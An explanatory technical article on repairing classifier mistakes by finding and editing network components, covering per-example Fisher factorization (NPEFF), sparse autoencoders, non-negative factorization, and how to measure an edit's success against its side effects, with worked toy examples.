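# Steering Neural Network Components Toward Chosen Concepts to Repair Classifier Errors

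## Components, concepts and what it means to repair a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as labelling a photograph "horse" or "zebra", or a pair of questions "duplicate" or "not duplicate". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted by training rather than picked by hand. When a classifier keeps making the same kind of mistake, its owner can collect more data and train it further. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, point out that this is costly and can change behaviour far beyond the requested fix. Another approach, from interpretability research (the study of what happens inside trained networks), is to break the network into parts, find the part connected with the mistake, and change the network there.

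### How a classifier reaches a prediction

A network's parameters, most of which are weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input, so they differ from image to image. The last layer of a typical image classifier converts the activations f(x) of an image x into one score per class, called a logit, using the rule z = Wf(x) + b, where W is a matrix of weights with one row per class and b holds one constant per class.

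An invented classifier with only two activations is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that one activation is high for images with the outline of a horse and the other for images with stripes, that the constants are all zero, and that the weights are these:

| Class | Weight on outline | Weight on stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1.5 | −1 |
| Zebra | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | −0.5 | 1 |

A dim photograph of a zebra produces an outline activation of 2 and a stripes activation of only 1. The horse logit is then 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2, the zebra logit is 1.5 and the tiger logit is 0. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total of the results, which gives about 57% for horse, 35% for zebra and 8% for tiger. The classifier therefore wrongly predicts "horse".

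The margin measures how wrong a prediction is. It is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes, here 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong, so a repair has to raise the margin above zero. Raising the zebra probability from 35% to 45% does not repair the error if horse still has a higher probability.

### Components and concepts

A component is one of the parts a method breaks a trained network's processing into. It is a direction or a matrix, together with a strength for each example. The images with the highest strengths show what kind of input the component goes with.

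Methods look for components in a network's activations, its parameters or its weight matrices. In the activations, a component is a direction, a fixed pattern of high and low values, and its strength is the amount of that pattern in a given image. Sparse autoencoders produce such components. They are small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the parameters, a direction is a list of changes, one for each parameter. For the invented classifier, which has six weights and three constants, that is a list of nine numbers. *NPEFF* (non-negative per-example Fisher factorization), by Matena and Raffel, uses directions in the parameters and gives each example a non-negative coefficient for every component. A method can also write a weight matrix such as W as a sum of simpler matrices, for instance one that holds the outline column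 and one that holds the stripes column, and treat each of these as a component.

Where to intervene in a network matters for repair. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe that a network's parameters, along with its nonlinearities and other architectural parts, implement its mechanisms, while activations only interact with them. Someone who has found a direction in the activations still has to work out which weights to change.

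A concept is a property that the user chooses and can name or show by examples, such as "striped" or "differs only in location". Sharkey and colleagues describe two opposite approaches, one that starts with components and investigates the role of each, and one that starts with a concept and searches the network for something that corresponds to it. Steering components toward a chosen concept combines the two.

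Two of NPEFF's components show how closely a component can match a concept and why the match remains uncertain. In an image classifier with 1,000 classes, Matena and Raffel found a component whose eight highest-ranked images were all zebras. The top 32 also included striped fish, molluscs and lizards. "Striped animal" therefore fits better than "zebra", but either name is a person's guess from a handful of pictures. In a classifier that decides whether two questions are duplicates, another component's top pairs were the same question about different places, such as the best eye hospital in Kolkata and in Pune.

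Such guesses need testing because, according to the review by Sharkey and colleagues, inspecting top examples often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space. The review also cites work on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. A user may also care about a concept for which the method has produced no component. For example, sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good direction for a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat data had one.

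### Four steps from a trained network to a repaired one

A repair by components goes through four steps.

1. Recover components. A method takes the trained network and a set of examples and returns directions or matrices, with a strength for each example. "Recovery" in the strict sense means that these match the parts the network really uses, and whether a given method achieves that is an open question at this stage.
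2. Expand the set toward a concept. In component set expansion, the user keeps the existing components fixed and learns extra ones on examples of particular interest, such as images that the classifier gets wrong. The fixed components account for the general processing and leave the new ones free for what is special about those examples.
3. Turn a component into a change of the network, for instance by moving the parameters a short distance along the component's direction.
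4. Check the result on examples that played no part in choosing the change.

The 2023 version of NPEFF contains all four. However, finding a sensitive direction is easier than finding a helpful one. This matters in the step from component to change, because a component can show which parameters matter for a group of predictions without showing which way to push them to make the model predict the right class. In the revised version of *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) say that their released code only disrupts behaviours and does not suffice for more sophisticated modification.

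The change can be an edit or an intervention. An edit is a lasting change to the parameters, so it applies to every later input. An intervention changes something for one input only, usually an activation during computation, and leaves the parameters as they were.

The dim zebra illustrates both. Suppose an engineer raises the zebra class's weight on stripes from 0.5 to 1.25. The zebra logit rises to 2.25 and the margin to +0.25, so the prediction is now correct. But the same weight is also used to score every other image. Suppose a photograph of a tiger has an outline activation of 1 and a stripes activation of 3. Before the edit, its tiger logit of 2.5 exceeded its zebra logit of 2. After the edit, its zebra logit is 4.25, so the classifier mislabels the tiger as a zebra, with a margin of −1.75.

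An intervention would avoid this. If the engineer raises the zebra photograph's stripes activation from 1 to 2 and changes nothing else, the logits are 1 for horse, 2 for zebra and 1 for tiger. This corrects the photograph's label without changing the tiger's, but the classifier will still label the next dim zebra a horse.

Published work does not always distinguish "editing" from "intervention". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports "causal editing" scores from a test that overwrites part of a language model's internal representation of "Paris" with values taken from "Tokyo". In a successful case, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. In this report, that counts as an intervention because the model's parameters do not change.

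### Success, side effects and the net count

One corrected image is weak evidence of a repair, because a large enough change to the right row of weights will correct almost any single image. The tiger example shows the harm such a change can do. A successful edit therefore corrects both the target error and similar errors that were not used to design it. A side effect is any change the edit makes to a prediction outside the target group, especially when a correct prediction becomes wrong.

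Research on editing facts in language models arrived at much the same division. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) changed where a model located Paris and scored the edited sentence, paraphrases of it, and sentences about neighbouring subjects such as Marseille, whose completions should not change. For image classifiers, Ropinski and Kranz define success on their error-fixing tasks as the fraction of targeted test errors that the edit corrects. The side effect is the fraction misclassified after the edit among test images outside the target group that the network had classified correctly. Their net score is success minus side effect. They compute all three measures on images held out from the editor.

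Fractions of this kind need care, because the groups behind them differ so much in size. Here is an invented case. A classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right. Among its 100 errors are 25 of the kind that the user wants to fix, and all 900 correct images lie outside that target group. After the edit the images divide as follows:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
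| Right before the edit | 870 | 30 |
| Wrong before the edit | 20 | 80 |

The edit has corrected 20 of the 25 target errors, a success of 0.80. It has broken 30 of 900 correct predictions, a side effect of about 0.03. The net score is 0.77, which looks excellent. Yet the classifier now gets 890 images right instead of 900, and anyone who cares about all errors equally has lost by the edit. (A user for whom the 25 target errors are far worse than ordinary ones might still accept it, but should know the price.)

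This hazard also arises with real classifiers. Ropinski and Kranz let large language models edit image classifiers, on tasks that included correcting errors and moving a concept to another class. For GPT-6 Astra, the mean net score on networks with standard training was 0.63. Yet accuracy on the full test sets ended 3 to 4 points below that of the unedited network for every training method they used.

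Counts of correct predictions before and after a repair are harder to misread. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) reports them for a cat-and-dog classifier, though it uses a correction pipeline with an error detector, not a weight edit. Correct predictions rose from 14,220 to 14,363, a net gain of 143 images. That gain could come from 143 corrections and no new errors, or from 500 corrections and 357 new errors, so a full account needs to report corrections and new errors separately. It also helps to know which kinds of errors were removed. On a second dataset, ISIC-2018, the pipeline cut what the paper classes as severe errors from 220 to 145, while what it classes as human-like errors rose from 94 to 105.

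### Good reconstruction, a working edit and real use

There are three kinds of claims about components, which differ in strength, and evidence for one is often treated as evidence for another. The first is that the components reconstruct the data well, meaning that their weighted sum is close to the activations, matrices or weights the method is meant to describe. The second is that an edit made with the components works. The third is that the components are the parts the network really uses.

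A set of components can reconstruct a network well without being the components the network uses. The weight table of the invented classifier can be split into an outline piece and a stripes piece, or into a piece that depends on the sum of the two activations and a piece that depends on their difference. Both splits reproduce the table exactly and give the same logits for every image, so quality of fit is no basis for choosing between them. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested sparse autoencoders on activations they had built from 3,200 known directions. In their more realistic setting, where some directions occur far more often than others, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

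Success in changing the network's output is stronger evidence because it shows that the component has an effect, but it is not conclusive. In the Paris and Tokyo test, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values, and the two scored 0.72 and 0.73 respectively. Directions frozen at entirely random values scored lower, between 0.57 and 0.62, so some learning did matter. But a good score on this test was not enough to distinguish learned directions from nearly random ones.

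Lasting edits raise the same difficulty. Hase and colleagues studied 652 facts in the language model GPT-J and compared how strongly a standard tracing method placed each fact in a given layer with how well an edit at that layer succeeded. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits worked well at most layers, including ones where tracing did not place the fact. Getting the desired answer by editing a layer therefore does not show that the old answer was stored there.

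Matena and Raffel make a similar distinction for NPEFF. Their experiments give causal evidence that certain directions in parameter space matter for certain groups of examples, but they acknowledge that the experiments do not prove that the model implements particular algorithms.

Editing a component may not give a good result, even if the classifier really uses it. In the invented classifier, the stripes activation feeds both the zebra score and the tiger score, so it is correct to call it a component. But because both scores depend on it, the edit that corrected the zebra also made the result for the tiger worse.

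## Recovering components from per-example Fisher matrices

The invented classifier has nine parameters, so an engineer can find the one that matters for a dim zebra by reading a table. The BERT language models that Matena and Raffel studied in 2023 have about 110 million parameters. For networks of that size, NPEFF measures how strongly the prediction for each example depends on every combination of parameters, then searches for patterns that many examples share. It assumes that a network has a fixed set of smaller computations, that any one example involves only a few of them, and that each computation uses much the same parameters wherever it occurs.

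### The per-example Fisher matrix

For an input x, a classifier gives each class y a probability p(y|x). The gradient ∇ log p(y|x) is a list with one number per parameter, namely the rate at which the logarithm of that probability rises as the parameter rises. Multiplying the list, written as a column, by itself written as a row produces a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. The per-example Fisher matrix, or PEF, is the average of these tables over the classes, where each class counts in proportion to the probability that the classifier itself assigns to it:

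F(x) = Σ p(y|x) · ∇ log p(y|x) · ∇ log p(y|x)ᵀ, summed over the classes y.

This formula does not use the correct label, so a PEF describes how the classifier arrives at its prediction and is the same matrix whether that prediction is right or wrong.

The matrix is useful because of its link to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. If δ is a small change to the parameters, the KL divergence between the old and the new prediction on x is approximately

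KL ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ.

The dim zebra from the invented classifier can serve as a check if we change only the zebra class's weight on stripes. The PEF entry for that weight is p(1 − p) times the square of the stripes activation, where p is the zebra probability. This gives 0.35 × 0.65 × 1², or about 0.23. Raising the weight by 0.75, the edit that corrected the photograph, should then change the prediction by a KL divergence of ½ × 0.23 × 0.75², or about 0.064. The exact KL divergence is 0.067, so the approximation holds well even for a change of that size.

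Lowering the weight by 0.75 gives the same estimate of 0.064 (the exact value is 0.058), but it moves the prediction for the photograph further from the right answer. The sign of δ cancels because δ enters the formula twice. A PEF can therefore identify a direction the model is sensitive to without showing whether moving that way helps.

### The factorization

NPEFF takes the PEFs of many examples, F₁, F₂ and so on, and approximates all of them with a small set of shared matrices:

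Fᵢ ≈ Σ Wᵢⱼ Hⱼ, summed over the components j.

Here Hⱼ is the matrix of component j, which Matena and Raffel call a pseudo-Fisher matrix, and Wᵢⱼ is the coefficient of that component for example i. (These coefficients are unrelated to the last layer's weight matrix, also written W.) The user picks the number of components, and the algorithm looks for the matrices and coefficients that minimize the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all matrix entries and examples.

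No coefficient may be negative, so that no component can cancel another's contribution. Substituting the sum for F in the KL formula splits the predicted effect of a parameter change on an example into one contribution per component, each zero or positive. A high coefficient means that disturbing the component's parameters will disturb the example's prediction.

The method has two versions, which allow different kinds of matrix for Hⱼ. In the low-rank version, Hⱼ = gⱼgⱼᵀ, where gⱼ is a single direction in parameter space, called the pseudo-Fisher vector. This version stores one scaled gradient per class. These gradients determine the PEF exactly, so the full matrix, which for BERT would have 110 million rows, is never written out. The diagonal version keeps only the diagonal of each PEF, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each parameter on its own. Hⱼ is then a diagonal matrix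 with no negative entries, and the task reduces to non-negative matrix factorization, a standard technique for writing a non-negative matrix as the product of two smaller ones. The diagonal version needs fewer computational resources when there are many classes, but it discards all information about how parameters act together.

Before the factorization, NPEFF divides each PEF by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that every matrix has norm 1. In their first trials without this step, Matena and Raffel obtained components that fitted a few outlying examples, probably those with very large PEFs, because squared error gives larger matrices more weight. For example, a 10% error on a PEF of norm 10 adds as much to the loss as missing a PEF of norm 1 altogether.

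### A case with two parameters

Suppose that a network has only two parameters and that three examples, A, B and C, have the PEFs below after scaling.

| Example | First row of PEF | Second row of PEF | Coefficient, component 1 | Coefficient, component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Two directions reproduce all three matrices exactly. Component 1, g₁ = (0.71, 0.71), moves both parameters the same way, and component 2, g₂ = (0.71, −0.71), raises the first parameter and lowers the second. The prediction on A responds only to changes along component 1, and the prediction on B only to changes along component 2. The prediction on C responds to both, with weights 0.8 and 0.6, so the top left entry of its matrix is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and the top right entry is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 ×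 0.5 = 0.1.

If the parameters move by 0.1 along g₁, the KL formula gives 0.005 for A, 0.004 for C and zero for B (assuming the PEFs had norm 1 from the start). The effect is larger for examples with larger coefficients.

The diagonal version cannot recover the components here, because the diagonals of A, B and C are (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7), which differ only in scale. The case is deliberately extreme, but any diagonal approximation risks losing information that distinguishes examples.

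### How the algorithm finds the components

The algorithm starts from random directions and random coefficients and improves them in turn. One step holds the directions fixed and multiplies each coefficient Wᵢⱼ by a ratio. The numerator is gⱼᵀFᵢgⱼ, the amount of the example's PEF that lies along the component's direction, and the denominator is the same quantity for the current reconstruction of that PEF. A coefficient therefore grows when the reconstruction has too little in that direction and shrinks when it has too much, and it never becomes negative. If example C starts with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 and the directions are already right, the first coefficient becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8 and the second becomes 0.6. One step is enough here because the two directions are at right angles, but components that overlap need more steps.

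The other step holds the coefficients fixed and updates the directions by gradient descent. It is needed because good coefficients cannot make up for wrong directions. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the two directions, the best reconstruction of example A has 0.5 in both diagonal entries but misses the two off-diagonal entries, which stay zero whatever the coefficients are.

If the initial random directions fit badly, the coefficient step can reduce the error most quickly by setting the coefficients to zero, and multiplicative updates can never make them nonzero again. Matena and Raffel therefore update only the directions at first (for 100 steps in their BERT runs) before they start updating the coefficients.

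The paper gives no proof that the procedure converges, only an argument that neither step should increase the error if the direction steps are small enough. In practice, it settled. In one BERT run of 1,500 steps, the coefficients had an average cosine similarity of over 95% with their final values by step 700 and over 99% by step 1,100. (Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers with the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones.) Because the problem is non-convex, the procedure may not settle on the best answer, and different starting points may lead to different final components.

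To find the coefficients of a new example, one computes its PEF, scales it, and repeats the coefficient update with all directions frozen. A fourth example with rows (0.7, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.7) would receive coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8. One can then check whether a component still groups similar examples in data that wasn't used to find it. Component set expansion also freezes directions.

### The 2023 experiments

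In 2023 Matena and Raffel applied the method to two BERT models and an image classifier, ResNet-50.

| Network | Task | Classes | Examples for finding components | Components | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 3 | 50,000 | 512 | 50,000 |
| BERT | Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 2 | 50,000 | 256 | 40,430 |
| ResNet-50 | Name the object in a photograph (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 20,000 | 512 | 30,000 |

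Matena and Raffel used the low-rank version for BERT and the diagonal version for ResNet-50, where they also ignored every class with a probability below 0.3%. The first BERT model was trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of text. To find its components, they used examples from a different collection, SNLI, because they wanted to see which rules of thumb the model applies to data it was not trained on.

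The striped-animal component came from ResNet-50. For another of its components, the top eight images showed school buses, and images further down the list generally contained a yellow vehicle. Many components combined simple properties such as colour or shape with more abstract ones, and the simple property often predicted the abstract one, as yellow does for school buses.

The sentence model's components looked more like strategies for the task. In one component's top pairs, the second sentence adds a detail that the first neither implies nor contradicts. For example, two men stand in a kitchen with a pot on the stove in the first sentence, and two men cook a pot of soup in the second. The model correctly answered "neutral", the label for such pairs. In another component's top pairs, a brown dog does something in the first sentence and an animal does it in the second, so the second sentence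 follows from the first.

Matena and Raffel judged that most components had some interpretable theme, but they did so by looking through top examples themselves, without independent raters or a count. The result also depended on the version used. Only about half the components seemed to have a theme when they ran the diagonal version on the sentence model, and far fewer did when they ran the low-rank version on ResNet-50, where the top images were also noisier. They suspect that they stored too few numbers for each PEF, since a PEF needs more when many classes are plausible.

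That allotment was small in every case. For the sentence model, the method kept the 65,536 largest of roughly 330 million numbers per example, or 0.02%. On a scale from 0 (the shortened matrix captures nothing of the original) to 1 (the two are identical), the most common score was about 0.15, and keeping four times as many numbers raised it only to between 0.2 and 0.25. The components therefore describe only a small part of each PEF. Runs that kept 16,384, 65,536 or 262,144 numbers found similar components, with average best-match similarities between 0.76 and 0.80, which is some evidence that the exact cut-off is not decisive. But all three runs discarded most of the matrix, so their agreement doesn't show whether the full PEFs would produce the same components.

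As a baseline, Matena and Raffel grouped examples by their activations near the end of the network using k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each example into exactly one of a chosen number of clusters. Most of the 128 clusters also had recognizable themes, but these differed from the themes of the NPEFF components. The average best-match similarity between clusters and components was only about 0.2, by a measure they concede is crude. They then ran TCAV, which tests whether moving activations toward a group of examples changes the probability of some class. Every NPEFF component of the sentence model and every k-means cluster passed, so the test cannot rank the two methods. As far as these experiments show, NPEFF's advantage over k-means is that its components are directions in the parameters, so one can move the network along them.

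### What the 2026 revision keeps and what it drops

Matena and Raffel published the revised paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, under its new title about language models. It keeps the PEF, the low-rank factorization, the alternating updates and the test that moves parameters along a component. It drops the diagonal version and, with it, the image classifier. It also drops component set expansion, the attempt to correct wrong predictions, and the test on a small network compiled from a known program. The evidence for the dropped parts, which include those closest to repairing a classifier, still comes from the 2023 preprint.

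The revision has a better way to store PEFs and much more thorough tests of component quality. Matena and Raffel now compress each gradient by a random projection instead of keeping only its largest numbers. They multiply the gradient's millions of numbers by a large matrix whose entries are mostly zero and otherwise 1 or −1 at random, which leaves perhaps a few thousand numbers. This approximately preserves inner products, the sums of pairwise products that measure how much two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Both steps of the algorithm can work from inner products, so the coefficients are nearly the same as without compression. On a sentiment task, projections to between 1,024 and 65,536 numbers gave components of similar quality, and even 128 numbers did only slightly worse.

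The drawback is that each component is now a compressed list instead of a direction in the parameters. Infinitely many parameter directions have the same projection, so Matena and Raffel choose among them with compressed sensing, which looks for a direction that closely matches the projection and whose entries have a small sum of absolute values. This favours directions with few large entries, so the reconstruction is good only to the extent that the true direction also has few large entries. Reconstruction usually takes at most a few seconds per component and is needed only for changing the network.

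They also introduced G-NPEFF, a variant that takes less computation because it replaces the PEF with the gradient for the predicted class alone. This hardly matters with two classes, because their probabilities sum to 1. Any change that raises one probability lowers the other, so the gradients for the two classes lie on the same line. The PEF then contains only the direction that G-NPEFF uses, and the two are identical once scaled to norm 1. With more classes, the PEF also captures what affects the classes the model did not predict.

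### Ratings and comparisons on SmolLM2

Most of the new experiments use SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter language model that acts as a classifier when prompted to choose a label. There are four tasks. In SST2, the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. In YAT (Yahoo Answers Topics), it assigns a question to one of 10 topics, and in CLINC150, it identifies which of 151 intentions, such as "pay bill", is behind a request to a digital assistant. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions with free-form answers, so the possible outputs are all the words and word pieces the model can produce next.

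This time Matena and Raffel had people check the themes. Raters saw groups of five examples from YAT or TriviaQA and said whether each group had a common theme. Half the groups were a component's top examples, and the other half were random. Counting "maybe" as yes, the raters saw a theme in 78% of the component groups for YAT and 90% for TriviaQA, compared with 3% and 1% of the random groups. Two people rated each group and agreed about 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Thinking gave similar answers, finding themes in 96% and 88% of the component groups and none of the random ones. The test covered only 50 of 2,048 components for each task, but the gap between component and random groups is far too large to be explained by people seeing themes that aren't there.

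The k-means clusters had already shown that a visible theme is an easy test to pass, so Matena and Raffel also counted how many components are tied to the task. They call a component prediction-tuned if the model gives the same answer on all of its top 16 examples. If those examples share the same correct label but not the same prediction, the component is label-tuned only. Label-tuned-only components are rarer and more interesting for repair, because the model must have got at least one of the 16 examples wrong even though the component groups them correctly. They are also unlikely to arise by chance. With two equally common labels, 16 random examples would all share a label about once in 33,000 draws.

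They compared NPEFF with G-NPEFF, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the model's activations, and gradient clustering. Gradient clustering computes the gradient for the predicted class on each example and groups examples with similar gradients. The centre of each cluster is a direction in the parameters, like a pseudo-Fisher vector, but each example belongs to only one cluster. The first figure is the percentage of components that are prediction-tuned, and the second is the percentage that are label-tuned only. TriviaQA has no fixed labels, so it has only the first figure.

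| Task | NPEFF | G-NPEFF | Gradient clustering | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 69.1 / 15.0 | 69.5 / 14.6 | 100 / 0 | 10.2 / 1.0 |
| YAT | 35.7 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 0.3 | 99.9 / 0 | 6.3 / 1.0 |
| CLINC150 | 22.9 / 20.5 | 87.1 / 1.8 | 96.9 / 0 | 3.5 / 6.3 |
| TriviaQA | 27.4 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 2.1 |

The first two columns match what the algebra predicts. NPEFF and G-NPEFF are almost identical on SST2, which has two classes, but differ widely on YAT and CLINC150, where G-NPEFF finds mostly groups of examples with the same prediction. Gradient clustering finds almost only such groups on the three labelled tasks, and none of its clusters there is label-tuned only. Matena and Raffel attribute this to the rule of one cluster per example. If several factors influence a prediction, which they call polygenic behaviour by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, a method that assigns each example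 to only one cluster will group it by the strongest factor.

NPEFF has the most label-tuned components on every task with labels. Its lead is wide on CLINC150 but slim on YAT, where it has 1.9% against 1.0% for the SAE, or very roughly 40 components against 20. The SAE may score low because activations hold a lot of information irrelevant to the answer, and an SAE has to represent all of it. Most of its directions could therefore describe the text well and still not qualify for either count. The table measures closeness to the task, which is useful for repairing a classifier, but it does not establish which method comes closer to the parts that the network uses. The same pattern of results appeared on a larger SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters and on GPT2 Medium, an older model from another family.

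On SST2, the label-tuned components contained information that the model was failing to use. Without worked examples in its prompt, SmolLM2 classified sentiment correctly 63.8% of the time. Matena and Raffel built a simple classifier from the components. Each component counts toward a label if at least 75% of its top 16 examples have that true label, and a review gets the label with the larger total of coefficients. This classifier was right 88.7% of the time, close to the 91.6% that the model reached with six well-chosen examples in its prompt. Gradient clusters used in the same way gave 84.8%. Part of the gain comes from supervision, because the method needs correct labels for the top examples, but the classifier only re-weights what NPEFF found in the model's own processing and changes no parameters.

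### How stable and how precise the components are

Because the decomposition starts from a random point, Matena and Raffel repeated it with five different seeds and paired each component in one run with its closest counterpart in another. With 32 components on SST2, the average similarity was 0.93 for paired directions and 0.83 for paired coefficients. With 512 components, these fell to 0.85 and 0.61. On CLINC150, 512 components gave higher similarities of 0.91 and 0.81. They suggest that a task as simple as SST2 has few major factors, so extra components pick up minor and noisy ones. The share of tuned components barely changed between seeds. A second run should therefore give a decomposition of similar quality, but its 512 components will probably differ, especially in how they rank examples.

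In both versions of the work, increasing the number of components tended to split broad ones into narrower ones. In the 2023 sentence model, for example, a component for contradictory words could split into one for colours and one for "cat" versus "dog". Reconstruction error on held-out examples from SST2 and CLINC150 was still falling at 2,048 components, so there was no natural stopping point.

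It remains hard to say what a component responds to. In one case study, the model judged all 128 of an SST2 component's top examples positive, and 106 of them named a person, typically an actor or director whose work the review praised. Matena and Raffel had a language model rewrite these reviews. Making them negative cut the average coefficient from 0.192 to 0.014, while removing the names only halved it, to 0.094. These results suggest that the component responds to praise for a named film-maker, but its coefficient was zero on some new sentences they wrote to fit that description exactly, including one on Tarantino's flair and rhythmic dialogue.

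The second case comes from YAT, where the top examples of one component were questions such as "What is your favorite Coldplay song?" The coefficient persisted under changes of spelling and even when "favorite" became "least favorite", which makes sense because the task is only to find the topic. It fell by more than half on average when "preferred" replaced "favorite". It was zero for "What is your favorite song?" because two other components represented the versions without a band's name. Someone who reads only a component's top examples will miss such boundaries, but they would still limit what an edit along that component affects.

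### The cost of computing PEFs

NPEFF's main practical drawback is the time it takes to compute PEFs. For SmolLM2 on a single A6000 graphics card, Matena and Raffel report 8 seconds per CLINC150 example, compared with 1.6 seconds for the gradient that G-NPEFF needs and 0.003 seconds for the activations that an SAE needs. For 12,000 examples, that comes to about 27 hours for PEFs, 5 hours for gradients, and 41 seconds for activations. This work is easy to split across machines, and the factorization afterwards is quick, at about 11 minutes for 512 components. Stopping the factorization early cut this to 18 seconds, though the share of label-tuned components fell from 21.3% to 10%. With SAEs, most of the time goes to training the autoencoder, which took nearly two hours on CLINC150.

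## Recovering components from activations and from weights

NPEFF finds its components in gradients, while most other methods factor a network's activations or its weights. Only components found in the weights are already parts of what an engineer would edit.

### Non-negative factorization of activations

An early method of the first kind is CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues published in 2022. It collects images that a classifier assigns to one class, cuts them into crops and runs each crop through the network up to a chosen layer. That layer must have no negative activations, which is true of the many layers that end by replacing negative numbers with zero. The activations of all crops form a matrix A with one row per crop, and CRAFT searches for two smaller non-negative matrices whose product comes close to it:

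A ≈ UH.

Each row of H is a direction in the activations, and each row of U lists how much of every direction one crop contains. NPEFF's diagonal version applies the same kind of factorization to PEFs. The user names a direction by looking at the crops with the highest coefficients for it, which for "zebra" might show stripes, legs or dry grass. If a direction seems to mix two concepts, CRAFT takes the crops where it is strong and factors their activations again at an earlier layer. CRAFT also ranks the directions by importance, by varying the coefficients and measuring how much the class score changes.

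CRAFT's results are easy to inspect, but it computes a separate, fairly small set of directions for each class. It does not link the stripes direction for "zebra" to the one for "tiger", even if the network uses the same activations for both, as the invented classifier does.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns one large dictionary of directions for all inputs. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has activations, because networks seem to represent more features than their layers have dimensions, an idea called superposition. The directions then have to overlap, since a layer with 768 activations has room for at most 768 directions at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that reading one feature therefore picks up some of the others, but that the features remain separable if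 only a few are present at a time.

An SAE describes a list of activations a as

a = Dz + error.

The columns of D are the directions, each of length 1, and z holds their strengths, nearly all of which are zero. An encoder computes z in a single pass. It multiplies a by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets most of the results to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimize

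‖a − Dz‖² + λR(z),

where R(z) penalizes non-zero strengths, often through their sum, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Some designs control the number of non-zero strengths more directly. TopK keeps the k largest, BatchTopK keeps k per input on average, and JumpReLU removes every strength below a learned threshold.

The dim zebra from the invented classifier has only two activations, 2 for outline and 1 for stripes, so it can be decomposed by hand. Suppose the dictionary contains an outline direction (1, 0) and a stripes direction (0, 1), and a larger dictionary adds a "zebra pattern" direction (0.8, 0.6) that combines the two.

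| Non-zero strengths allowed | Dictionary | Best description | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outline, stripes | 2 × outline | 1 |
| 1 | Outline, stripes, zebra pattern | 2.2 × zebra pattern | 0.16 |
| 2 | Outline, stripes | 2 × outline + 1 × stripes | 0 |

The sparsity setting therefore affects both the error and which concepts appear in the description. With one strength allowed, the larger dictionary describes the photograph as a zebra pattern and leaves out the stripes component, which an engineer might want to edit. With two strengths allowed, the larger dictionary has two exact answers, because 1.67 × zebra pattern + 0.67 × outline also gives (2, 1). A penalty on the sum of the strengths selects this second answer because its strengths add up to 2.33 instead of 3.

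A larger dictionary lowers the error, but it can do so by adding ever narrower directions, a tendency researchers call feature splitting. For example, a direction for "dim zebra" at (0.89, 0.45) would describe this photograph perfectly with a single strength of 2.24. At the extreme, a dictionary with one direction per photograph would fit every photograph but would not show what they have in common.

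### Directions that overlap

An encoder that picks all its directions at once can double count what overlapping directions share. For example, a simple encoder might score each direction by its inner product with the activations and keep the two highest scores. For the dim zebra, the zebra pattern scores 2.2, the outline 2 and the stripes 1. Adding 2.2 × zebra pattern to 2 × outline gives (3.76, 1.32) instead of (2, 1), because the encoder has counted the outline twice. Training can reduce this. But Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, note that recovery in one pass is guaranteed in theory only when the directions overlap very little, and concepts in natural data may overlap a lot.

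Their alternative, MP-SAE, builds on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the direction that best matches the activations, subtracts that direction's contribution and repeats the search on what is left. For the dim zebra, the first step picks the zebra pattern at 2.2, which leaves (0.24, −0.32). The second step picks the outline, but only at 0.24, because the zebra pattern has already accounted for most of it. The squared error falls from 5 to 0.16 and then to about 0.10. The error never increases from one step to the next, but these two steps did not find either of the exact answers.

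The theory of superposition also suggests that using a single pass limits recovery. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k non-zero features needs a layer whose width is nearly k². Sparse optimization can succeed with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. With 20 features present, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the linear map needs 400 activations and sparse optimization needs 20. An SAE's encoder is slightly more flexible than a linear map because it also sets small results to zero.

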